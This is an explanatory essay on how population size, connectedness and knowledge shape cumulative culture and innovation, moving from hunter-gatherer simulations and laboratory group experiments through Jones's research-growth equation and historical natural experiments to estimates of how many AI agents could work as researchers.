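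Moving camp can maintain such networks when populations shrink. Zonker, Padilla-Iglesias and Djurdjevac Conrad (2023), in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, simulated foragers in Central Africa over the past 120,000 years. In the model, each camp moves towards better land, keeps some distance from its neighbours and learns from those within range. Camps that grow too large split, and those that shrink too far try to join another. The simulated foragers kept varied and elaborate cultures through sudden climate changes and population collapses, because moving kept them from becoming isolated. The effect differed between tools, which people can improve step by step, and things like songs and stories, where a more complex version is not necessarily better.

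If real foragers behaved this way, a fall in population need not have led to a loss of skills, which would help to explain why census numbers predict their toolkits so badly. But part of the resilience comes from the simulation's assumption that when two camps merge, the combined camp immediately has all the technical knowledge of both. A real famine or epidemic could kill the last person who knew how to make a particular tool before the survivors reached their neighbours.

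## Laboratory groups of different size and connection

People who lost a craft may also have lost neighbours, changed their diet and lived through a drought in the same few centuries, and nobody can repeat those centuries with a larger population to test its effect. In a laboratory, experimenters set the size of each group, decide who can see whose work and assign volunteers at random. If the larger groups do better, the cause is their size, not richer land or better weather. Experimenters can also watch how people learn. Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) point out in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* that archaeologists cannot observe whether people in the distant past copied one person or several, or whether they copied the most successful.

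Most of these experiments take one of two forms. In some, group members work for many rounds and can look at one another's results. In others, called transmission chains, people do the task and leave, and newcomers who have seen their results take over as the next generation.

### Nets, knots and jigsaws

In 2013 the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested whether small groups lose difficult skills. They divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for a computer game, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to draw an arrowhead and a fishing net. Nets were harder to draw and more likely to fail, but a good one earned more. In later rounds, players could see the others' results and copy one of their designs. Arrowheads improved and nets kept their quality only in the groups of 8 and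 16. Small groups were much more likely to give up nets permanently.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. A group keeps a skill as long as one member uses it, so a group of sixteen is more likely to keep it than a group of two. They argued that, given this advantage, more of the large groups should have kept making nets than did.

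Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, instead estimated an 80 per cent chance that a person working alone would be making only arrowheads by the last round. If group members choose independently, the chance that all N of them have abandoned nets is 0.8^N, which is 64 per cent for a pair and 3 per cent for a group of sixteen. The table compares the numbers this implies with the observed results.

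| Group size | Number of groups | Expected to abandon nets | Abandoned nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.3 | 1 |

The match is close, so Derex was right that the larger groups did not do worse than expected. But the close match also means that nets survived in large groups mostly because someone happened to keep making them, and that small groups lost nets by chance rather than through the decline in skill that Henrich's model describes. Individuals in larger groups made nets somewhat more often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The improvement in arrowheads, which Andersson and Read did not dispute, fits Henrich's model better.

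In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) varied the number of people a learner could copy. Their volunteers drew a symbol with complicated image-editing software or tied a difficult knot. Each transmission chain had either one or five people per generation, and learners in the five-person chains could copy anyone in the previous generation. In the five-person chains, the drawings became more complex as the written instructions improved, and the knots were more likely to survive. Learners in these chains mostly copied the best person, as Henrich's model assumes.

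Kempe and Mesoudi tested whether people could also gain by combining what several others had done. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to do as much as they could of a 100-piece jigsaw without the picture. The students were divided into ten chains of four generations, five with one person per generation and five with three. Everyone after the first generation could see the previous generation's unfinished puzzles but had to start their own from scratch. The average number of pieces joined rose over the generations in the three-person chains but not in the one-person chains.

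The number of different pieces that the three puzzles together covered also rose, which suggests that people were taking one corner from one puzzle and another corner from the next. A jigsaw is well suited to this because any two correct fragments fit the same picture. Kempe and Mesoudi mention a similar result for written texts by Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas, who found that more of a text survived retelling when each person read two earlier versions instead of one.

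### Paper planes

Larger groups had no advantage in other tasks. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible, after watching one, two or three others fold theirs. The planes flew no farther in chains where each person watched more people.

Several explanations are possible. Henrich and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for numbers to matter. Kempe and Mesoudi think that combining two good plane designs often produces one that flies worse than either. Also, people with three models had less time to study each, because the time for watching was fixed.

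Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, repeated the experiment with 543 students and removed the last problem. Everyone had 90 seconds to study each plane, with its best flight distance written beside it, and then five minutes to fold their own. The chains had eight generations of one, two or four people. Another 31 students worked alone and folded eight planes in a row.

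| Condition | Chains | Change in flight distance from first to last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One model | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two models | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four models | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups' planes varied more, and their best plane in the first generation flew further. Both should have helped them improve, but people with two or four models to learn from made no detectable progress.

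Fay and his colleagues think the extra planes overloaded people's memory. Someone studying four planes has to remember the shape of each, how to fold it and how far it flew, which makes twelve items, and working memory holds only about four. As evidence, they compared photographs and found that new planes resembled earlier ones less in the larger groups.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. They rated 1,449 pairs of photographs, exactly the number needed to pair every plane with every plane its maker had seen. A student who copied one of four planes perfectly and ignored the other three would therefore still have a low average similarity. People were also about equally inclined to copy the better planes in every condition. The planes in larger groups had more folds, which fits Kempe and Mesoudi's idea that people were mixing incompatible designs. Fay and colleagues accept that they cannot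 separate the two explanations.

J. P. Martens objected that in real life people pay more attention to those with prestige, which would have let the larger groups benefit from their better planes. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues call this plausible but say they deliberately left out such influences to isolate the effect of size. They add that prestige is only one way to avoid overload, since people can also write things down or meet in pairs, so that they deal with one new idea at a time.

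Derex and Mesoudi make a related criticism in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*. Learners in Henrich's model choose whom to copy, and the experiment took away much of that choice, which is a good reason not to treat its result as a refutation of the model. But the students could see which plane had flown furthest, so prestige would not have helped them identify the best one. It could only have spared them from studying the others. The experiment therefore resembles one real situation, in which people have more examples in front of them than they can absorb and no easy way to skip the bad ones.

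Larger groups did not do better in the two paper-plane experiments, but by 2020 Derex and Mesoudi could list five experiments, from four research teams, in which larger groups did. In most of the chain experiments, though, each learner in a larger generation also had more people to learn from, so size and connectedness changed together.

### When full contact holds a group back

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size fixed and varied only who could see whose work. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual disease. A remedy was a mixture of three ingredients. The six starting ingredients made 56 possible mixtures, and two of these produced a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To get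 further, a group needed both A3 and B3.

Each player had 72 attempts. In 12 of the groups, everyone saw the results of all five other members after every attempt. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 attempts, players in these groups saw only their partner's results. After that, one person at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair.

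| | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 | 11 |
| Found B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Found both | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both then combined them. There were few groups, but a contrast as large as seven to none would occur less than 1% of the time if the type of connection made no difference.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When one player found a useful ingredient, the others took it up within two attempts almost 70 per cent of the time. But this put all six on the same path. The best mixture of starting ingredients was worth 48 points, while any mixture with A1 earned a bonus of 43 points on top of the value of its ingredients, so a player who went back to look for B1 had to accept much lower scores in the meantime. On average, the fully connected groups produced their best remedy after 35 attempts and made no further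 progress in the remaining 37.

Isolation only sometimes preserved variety. Five of the partly connected groups failed to find both A3 and B3. In three of them, all the pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but visitors showed the less successful pairs a better remedy, and everyone switched to it before anyone finished the second path.

An earlier experiment, run by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in 2012, seems to contradict these results. People searched a map for the most valuable spot, and the better-connected groups did best even though the map had many misleading peaks. Derex and Boyd point out that players could jump from any spot to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape in one move. In Derex and Boyd's own game, as in much of technology, people could make some discoveries only after making others.

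### Spreading a find or keeping variety

A small example shows why neither complete contact nor complete isolation is best in such cases. Suppose six people can pursue two lines of discovery, each with three steps, and that a further invention requires both lines. Each group picks one line at random. At every step, each member has an even chance of finding the way forward. The whole group moves on if anyone succeeds and is stuck if nobody does. A group of n people therefore finishes its line with probability (1 − 0.5ⁿ)³. At the end, all the groups meet and share what they have.

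| Arrangement | Chance that at least one line is finished | Chance that both are finished |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six | 95% | 0% |
| Two groups of three | 89% | 22% |
| Three pairs | 81% | 21% |
| Six people alone | 55% | 9% |

The single group is the most likely to finish a line, because everyone benefits from every find. But it can never make the combined invention, because it follows only one line. People working alone try both lines often enough but seldom finish either. The groups of two and three do best on the combined invention.

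In tasks like this, a larger population helps people finish both lines only if some of them are kept apart for a while. Sixty people in one group would almost certainly finish one line but would have no chance of finishing both. Split into ten groups of six, they would finish both more than 99 per cent of the time.

How long groups should stay apart depends on how fast ideas spread. Derex and Boyd argue that dividing a population makes a difference only if its groups invent things faster than they share them. If invention is slow, even rare visits will lead every group to the same line of technology before a second has developed. Isolation also has a drawback that their game left out. Players could look up how to make any ingredient, so pairs never forgot anything, whereas a real group of two would soon lose a difficult craft.

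Close contact is better when skills are hard to keep, when partial solutions can be combined into a whole, or when people need an answer quickly. Variety matters more when ideas are easy to preserve and the next advance depends on things that no single line of development produces. In a simulation reported in *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) found that, for a population of a given size, an intermediate level of division led to the most cultural accumulation.

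Contact had a similar drawback in a different simulation, in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*. Larger populations kept more skills, while better-connected populations became more proficient at fewer skills. This change happened suddenly once people had about five contacts each.

### Knowing what to try

Henrich's model leaves out what learners understand about the task. In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) argue that the study of culture has concentrated on copying and neglected the abilities that produce something to copy. They cite bumblebees that had to pull a string to get food. Once one bee knew how, the technique spread to most of the colony's foragers, but hardly any bee could work it out alone, so even a larger colony of good copiers would need an inventor.

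In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) tested how much people's inventions depend on semantic knowledge, meaning what they already know about objects and their uses. They recruited 1,243 people online to play a game of about ten minutes, alone or in groups of six. Players started with six items, such as a stone and a branch, and could combine them to discover up to 178 more. Half the players saw pictures of the items and the rest saw abstract symbols, but the same combinations worked for both.

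Groups that saw pictures discovered about 70 per cent more items than groups that saw symbols. The groups that saw symbols did no better than computer programs that combined items at random, even though their members could copy one another. Among groups that saw pictures, the more often members looked at one another's discoveries, the more the group gained from knowing what the items were. Players chose to learn from the top scorer more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among five people. This supports Henrich's assumption that people copy the best performer, at least when everyone can see the scores.

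The experiment compared only individuals with groups of six, so the evidence about larger groups comes from the accompanying simulations. Simulated populations of 100 discovered about twice as many items with both semantic knowledge and social learning as with social learning alone. Semantic knowledge also helped in smaller populations.

The arithmetic of the game shows how understanding can make up for a smaller group. Ten items make 285 combinations of up to three. If one of these is useful and each person has time to try ten at random, it takes about 20 people to have an even chance of finding it. If their knowledge correctly rules out four-fifths of the combinations, four people are enough. This reasoning fits a further simulation, *Innovation rate and population structure moderate the effect of population size*, in which population size mattered mainly when populations were small, and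 less when innovations were frequent.

But a population's understanding also depends on its past size. People learn from others what stones and branches are good for, and in the simulations by Yaman and colleagues, social learning improved each individual's knowledge by supplying more examples of what worked. Understanding has a drawback similar to that of full contact, because people who share the same ideas about what makes sense will neglect the same odd combinations. Large simulated populations sometimes did better when some individuals tried things at random than when everyone generalised from past successes.

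### From an hour's work to a society

Henrich and colleagues challenge their critics to explain why group size has such a strong effect in the laboratory if it is unimportant elsewhere. Part of the answer is that experimenters choose the task. Jigsaws and paper planes gave opposite results with groups of about the same size, and Derex and Boyd designed a game in which progress eventually required two separate paths. The result of their game is convincing for technologies that develop this way, but only historians of technology can find out how many do. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* recommends deliberately varying the task, as Caldwell and two colleagues did with knots of different complexity. That would at least show which features of a craft make group size matter.

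Extending these results from 16 people to thousands is harder. In Henrich's formula, going from 1 learner to 16 raises skill by as much as going from 1,000 to 16,000. In Kremer's model, the second increase has a thousand times the effect of the first. None of these experiments had groups large enough to show which is more accurate, so they support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

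Laboratory tasks are also quicker to learn than some real crafts. A student can learn to fold a paper plane in five minutes, but Singh and colleagues report that boys in the New Guinea village of Langda begin learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level. An apprentice who spends ten years on one craft cannot sample the methods of many masters, however many live nearby. Real learners may therefore gain less from a large population than students who can switch whom they copy in a few seconds. But skills that take so long to learn are easier to lose, which would make small populations more vulnerable than the experiments suggest.

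Based on laboratory findings, Derex and Boyd expect populations with more signs of separate group identities, such as distinctive beads, to have more complex technology than populations of the same size with fewer signs. To test this fairly, archaeologists would have to leave ornaments out of their measure of complexity, because they usually count beads as evidence of a complex culture.

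## Modern research: more researchers, harder ideas

The history of modern research comes close to an experiment that no laboratory can run, comparing sixteen people with a million. The number of researchers has grown many times over since 1930, and output since then is well recorded. In Kremer's simple equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, so growth should have kept accelerating, but it barely did. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) puts growth in American income per person at 1.75 per cent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95 per cent a year from 1950 to 1994. Within the later period, growth slowed from 2.20 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74 per cent after 1970.

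Several leading growth models of the early 1990s shared Kremer's prediction. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted these models, and proposed a modified equation for research that does not require growth to accelerate.

### Jones's equation

If L is the number of researchers and A the stock of knowledge, then

new knowledge per year = δ L^m A^f

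where δ is a constant. The exponent m describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If some of them duplicate one another's work, m is lower, and at 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow of discoveries. It could also be above 1, if researchers gain enough from specialising and from one another's company.

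The exponent f describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if past discoveries help, for example by providing better instruments, and negative if the remaining discoveries are harder because people made the easiest ones first. If f is zero, these effects cancel out, and a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount of knowledge every year.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

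growth rate of A = δ L^m / A^(1−f)

Kremer's simple case has m and f both equal to 1. A then drops out, the growth rate is δL, and doubling the number of researchers doubles growth for good. But if f is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower percentage growth. Economists call this diminishing returns to research. Growth can stay constant only if the numerator rises as fast as the denominator. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the numerator grows at m × n, and the denominator grows at 1 − f times the growth rate of A. Therefore

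long-run growth rate of A = m n / (1 − f)

The formula now includes the growth rate of the research population but not its size. With m at 1 and f at −2, a research population that grows by 3 per cent a year produces 1 per cent annual growth in knowledge, whether it has a thousand members or a million.

Size still affects the level of knowledge. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 3 per cent a year, knowledge at first grows by 2 per cent a year instead of 1, but the increase fades, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. The stock of knowledge ends up 26 per cent larger than it would have been without the doubling. How quickly the boost fades depends heavily on f. In Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, growth takes 14 years to fall halfway from 2 per cent back to 1 per cent if f is −2, but 203 years if f is 0.8.

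Some economists tried to avoid the conclusion that lasting growth requires a growing population. In their models, a larger population makes more kinds of product and its researchers spread across them, so the number working on each product stays the same. Jones (1998) replied in *Growth* that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, economic growth again speeds up as population rises. Long-run growth again depends on population growth if the number of products rises more quickly. These models also require f to be exactly 1 for each product, a condition researchers can check.

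### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) was the first large attempt to measure this. It compared research effort with the resulting progress in various industries, products and firms. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

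One can estimate f from figures like these. When growth is steady, 1 − f equals m times the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. Research on chips grew by between 6 and 7 per cent a year while chip density grew by about 35 per cent, so if m is 1, 1 − f is about 0.2. The table gives the estimates that Jones reports from this work. The last column shows how much research effort has to rise each time the technology doubles to keep the technology's growth rate constant.

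| | f (if m = 1) | Research effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy | −2 | 8 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | −5 to −6 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Chips are the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, but they are the mildest case in the table. Research effort rose 18-fold while chip density rose several hundred thousandfold. The estimate for the whole economy is much worse, because productivity growth was flat or falling while the number of researchers rose steeply. Bloom and his colleagues also found diminishing returns in almost all the other areas they studied, which included cotton, wheat, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and individual firms.

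These estimates cannot separate duplication from difficulty. If m is 0.5, then f for the whole economy is −0.5 instead of −2, which fits the data just as well. The distinction matters when a research population grows suddenly. A low m makes the extra researchers less useful from the start, while a low f lets them make rapid progress at first and slows them down later.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

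Part of the disagreement is about what "harder" means. An essay in an OECD book describes an alternative standard, under which ideas are not getting harder to find if a constant number of researchers produces constant absolute gains. American corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year between 1980 and 2008, while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. As yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels, that yearly gain fell from 1.5 per cent of the yield to 1 per cent. In Jones's equation this is the case where f is zero. Both sides can accept the corn figures, and both positions imply that a constant number of researchers cannot sustain constant percentage growth.

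But an f of zero is far from the −5 or −6 in the table. The difference must come largely from which research and years each calculation includes. If scientists moved from other crops to corn, corn research rose even though total agricultural research did not. Estimates for single products are therefore less certain than their precise figures make them seem.

More recent studies question whether research itself has become less productive. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, found that firms obtain more patents for a given amount of research than they used to. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in output per worker has stayed fairly steady over four decades, but the growth that patents do not account for has declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that markets are to blame, because firms with valuable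 inventions now find it harder to sell them and win customers from competitors.

A patent is not a fixed amount of knowledge, and firms can split one invention into several patents. The steady link with productivity partly answers that objection. Alternatively, new knowledge may be losing its value sooner. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, cite a study of American manufacturers by Ando and others, who estimate that the returns to a firm's research have risen since the late 1970s, but that rivals now make its results obsolete faster, so less useful knowledge accumulates. If that is right, many inventions replace earlier ones instead of adding to them. Extra researchers would still raise growth by less than expected from their numbers, but the cause would be rivalry.

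Aghion and his colleagues sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A typical topic grew, peaked and declined, but new topics kept replacing old ones, and total output continued to rise. This is a good reason not to judge all research by one maturing technology, but it is weak evidence about ideas because the study counts articles and citations. The number of articles also grew by only 3.2 per cent a year, while the number of authors grew by 4.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that authors were publishing more of their work in journals outside the sample. In any case, new topics do not explain away the result for the American economy, which includes new industries as well as old ones.

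### Eight million newcomers in West Germany

Trends over time cannot show what would have happened with more people. After the Second World War, however, about eight million ethnic Germans who had fled or been expelled from Eastern Europe arrived in West Germany, raising its population by almost 20 per cent. They were similar to the existing population in age and education. In *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, Peters (2022) used their arrival to test whether a larger population raises productivity.

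The expellees could not choose where to live. The American and British military governments sent them mainly to rural areas, where bombs had destroyed fewer homes. Peters compared more than 500 counties, allowing for population density, wartime damage and pre-war economies. He also used each county's distance from the expellees' former homes, because nearer counties tended to receive more of them.

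Counties where the expellees' share of the population was ten percentage points higher had about 13 per cent more people in 1950. There was no detectable effect on income that year, but by 1961 income in these counties was roughly 5 to 6 per cent higher and manufacturing's share of jobs was about 2.5 percentage points higher. Comparing counties cannot show the effect on the whole country, so Peters used a model to estimate it. The model implies that the newcomers lowered income per person by about 3 per cent at first but had raised it by about 12 per cent after 25 years.

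Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment with the same main title, *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, found that Peters had calculated "income per capita" differently in different years. For 1961 he divided output by an unusual German statistic, a county's population plus twice its net inflow of commuters. For 1935 and 1950 he divided firms' total sales by population. When Ciccone and Nimczik divided 1961 output by the actual population, the effect became statistically insignificant in nearly all their comparisons, but it was strong when they divided by the number of people working in the county.

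In *Update regarding data source*, Peters (2024) accepted that his wording had caused confusion but said he had meant to measure output per worker. He added that using the actual number of local workers left his results essentially unchanged. Output per worker is the better measure of productivity, since commuters produce in one county and live in another. So the two sides agree on the result that matters most here, although Ciccone and Nimczik also doubt that the distance-based method can establish cause.

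Better evidence comes from a border that existed for only four years. The French authorities kept most expellees out of their occupation zone, while the Americans admitted them to the neighbouring one. In *The Long-Run Effects of Immigration* (2024), Ciccone and Nimczik compared towns and villages close to the border between the two zones in south-west Germany. Before 1945 the two sides did not differ significantly in population density, income or industry. Since 1950 the American side has always been over 20 per cent more densely populated. Today it has 13 per cent higher output per worker, 8 per cent higher wages, 12 per cent higher rents and more patents. Ciccone and Nimczik found no evidence that other causes, including a motorway, schooling and the occupiers' policies, explained the gap.

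This is strong evidence that extra people can raise productivity, but it does not measure the exponents in Jones's equation. A factory can use a new design on either side of a former border, so a difference that has lasted for decades must come from things that spread less easily than designs. The researchers found that workers on the denser side were better matched to firms, that firms bought more from suppliers, and that transport was better. The town with more people may also have taken some business from its neighbour.

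### Surnames and patents in American counties

In *How Social Structure Drives Innovation*, Posch, Schulz and Henrich (2024) asked whether innovation depends on who the people in a place are and how they mix. Like Winkler and colleagues, they used surnames as a sign of varied backgrounds. They used every surname in the American censuses from 1850 to 1940 to calculate each county's surname entropy, which is higher when people are spread across many surnames rather than concentrated in a few. Surnames tended to go with particular occupations, ancestries and kinds of invention, so a county with more varied surnames probably had more varied knowledge.

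Inventive counties might have attracted more kinds of people. The researchers used the timing of immigration to address this, because the same newcomers can raise entropy in one county and lower it in another. A county with 900 Smiths and 100 Rossis, for example, has an entropy of 0.33. Another 100 Rossis would raise it to 0.47, but another 100 Smiths would lower it to 0.30. The researchers predicted such changes from when people with each surname reached America and which places were attracting immigrants in general at the time.

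Between 1900 and 1940, an increase of one standard deviation in surname entropy raised patents per 1,000 residents by 139 per cent of the average. For breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, the figure was 121 per cent. One standard deviation was about the difference in 1940 between Manhattan and a Pennsylvania county 100 miles away with two small cities. The result held when the researchers allowed for changes in population size and the number of recent immigrants. Later diversity did not predict earlier patents, which is evidence against the idea that invention attracted diversity.

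In more diverse counties, people with the same surname were less likely to live close together, family ties were weaker, and inventors worked with a wider range of people. These patterns support the collective-brain theory. The final version, *How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation* (2026), reports that rising diversity increased the quantity and quality of innovation, within counties and for individual inventors. Anna Kremer's *How local diversity in Germany affects innovation* (2025) also reports more patents in German municipalities with more varied surnames, though this is only an association.

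The American effect may be smaller than it looks, because most counties produced few patents, and an increase that is large compared with the average can still be a small number of inventions. Because the result holds for populations of the same size, it is evidence that variety and connectedness matter, but it reveals little about the effect of population size.

### When richer societies stopped having more children

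Diminishing returns to research do not explain by themselves why growth stopped accelerating, because they could have existed throughout history. What changed was the link from technology back to population. Combining Kremer's Malthusian assumption, that better technology feeds more people, with Jones's equation gives

growth rate of population ∝ p^(m − (1−f)(1−α))

where p is population and 1 − α is land's share of output. With m at 1, f at zero and land's share at one-third, the exponent is two-thirds. Each doubling of population then raises its growth rate by 59 per cent, even though ideas are getting harder to find. This is why Jones could accept Kremer's evidence for the distant past but reject the prediction for the twentieth century. But if f is −2, the exponent is zero and population grows at a constant rate. So if growth really did accelerate over thousands of years, ideas cannot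 have been as hard to find then as the modern estimate for the American economy implies.

The feedback ended with the demographic transition, in which death rates fall as a country develops and birth rates follow. Population grows quickly until birth rates catch up, but eventually extra income no longer leads to extra people. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent. Kremer's fitted line, extended to today's eight billion people, would predict annual growth of more than 4 per cent.

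Growth in rich countries continued because they put a larger share of their people into research and educated them for longer. Jones breaks down the American growth rate since 1950, about 2 per cent a year, as follows.

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Growing population | 0.3 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
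| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the split between population and the share doing research depends on an assumed value of one-third for m/(1 − f). Most of these sources of growth must run out eventually. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 per cent, and American schooling has already levelled off. In his model, only the 0.3 points a year from population growth could continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing.

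A falling population would be worse for invention than a constant one. The next table uses Jones's equation with m = 1 and f = −2. It assumes that knowledge is now growing by 1 per cent a year and sets today's level of knowledge at 1.

| Change in number of researchers per year | Knowledge after 100 years | Knowledge in the end |
|---|---|---|
| +3% | 2.7 | No limit |
| None | 1.6 | No limit, but ever slower growth |
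| −0.5% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| −1% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

If the number of researchers keeps shrinking by a constant percentage, the total amount of research ever done is finite, so knowledge approaches a ceiling. After a century, though, a research population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year has only about a tenth less knowledge than one that stays constant, because ideas get harder to find for both. The equation is optimistic because knowledge in it never decreases, unlike skill in Henrich's model of Tasmania. Writing protects much of what modern societies know, but it does not preserve every skill.

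The number of researchers need not fall as soon as the population does. Jones argues that the world has missed out on many talented inventors because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to careers in research. Bringing them in could raise the number of researchers for decades, though not forever. Machines might also do more of the research. Aghion, Jones and Jones explore this possibility with the same equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

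### Why small rich countries keep up

Jones warns against applying his equation to each country separately, because nearly all countries eventually benefit from ideas from elsewhere. If it did apply that way, Luxembourg and Singapore would be far behind. The L that matters for Luxembourg is the number of researchers in the whole world. If the leading countries' technology improves by 2 per cent a year and a small country copies everything five years late, it stays about 10 per cent behind, however few people it has.

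The surname study does not contradict this, although it found that a county's diversity had little effect on patents in neighbouring counties. Patents record where people invent things, and anyone with the necessary skills and permission can use an invention elsewhere.

Education helps people use technology from abroad and also makes workers more productive. Americans' average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year raised a worker's productivity by roughly 5 to 7 per cent. This accounts for the half a percentage point of annual growth in the table. In an economic model by Robert Lucas, education can produce growth indefinitely, even without any increase in population. Jones objects that this works only if people whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill also learn twice as much in each hour of study. There is almost no evidence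 that they do. The model also implies that countries with more schooling should have grown permanently faster than others, which did not happen.

Institutions affect whether a country puts its people and capital where they are most productive. Jones cites an estimate that falling discrimination against women and Black Americans added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. In Italy and Spain, by contrast, productivity fell for two decades, though neither country had lost access to the world's stock of ideas. Jones concludes that they must have been making worse use of their workers and capital.

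## AI agents as a population of inventors

People take decades to raise and educate, so the number of human researchers can grow only slowly. An AI company can start another instance of a model in seconds if it has a free chip. Companies now run many instances as agents, which work through long tasks on their own, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. If agents can do research, they might count toward L, the number of researchers in Jones's equation, and L could then grow faster than it ever has.

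In the human cases, though, a large population helped most when people learned from one another, kept what they had learned and tried different things. Instances of one model can share and store knowledge far more easily than people. But they may try fewer different things, because copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas.

### How many agents could run at once

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, roughly estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It measured their output in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. Its GPT-5 model probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A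 separate estimate, based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends, was about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's final median estimate was 19 trillion.

The number of tokens that equals a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and at that rate 19 trillion tokens match a day's thinking by 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. By that measure, an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common guess at the brain's gives only about 100,000.

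A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the supply of AI chips could support. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production of these chips. From projected shipments of this memory between 2025 and 2027, they worked out how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is between 33 and 171 million agents running the most capable models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, so they would supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

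The number of agents per chip varies widely. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a benchmark in which each GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once and each older H200 ran 1.4. If the cheaper model in Li and Bye's estimate runs at the GB300 rate, 1.9 billion agents need about 33 million chips, and each agent using a top model needs between a fifth of a chip and a whole chip.

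Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power rose 2.6-fold. Better chips help to explain the difference. If capacity keeps growing at that pace, the number of agents could double every five or six months, while the human population takes more than 70 years to double. Li expects the pace to slow.

These figures are upper limits on the number of inventors. Some chips will sit unused until data centres are ready for them, and others will be used to train new models. No single company will have all the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. An hour of an agent's work may also be worth less than an hour of a person's. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, and none met the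 standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

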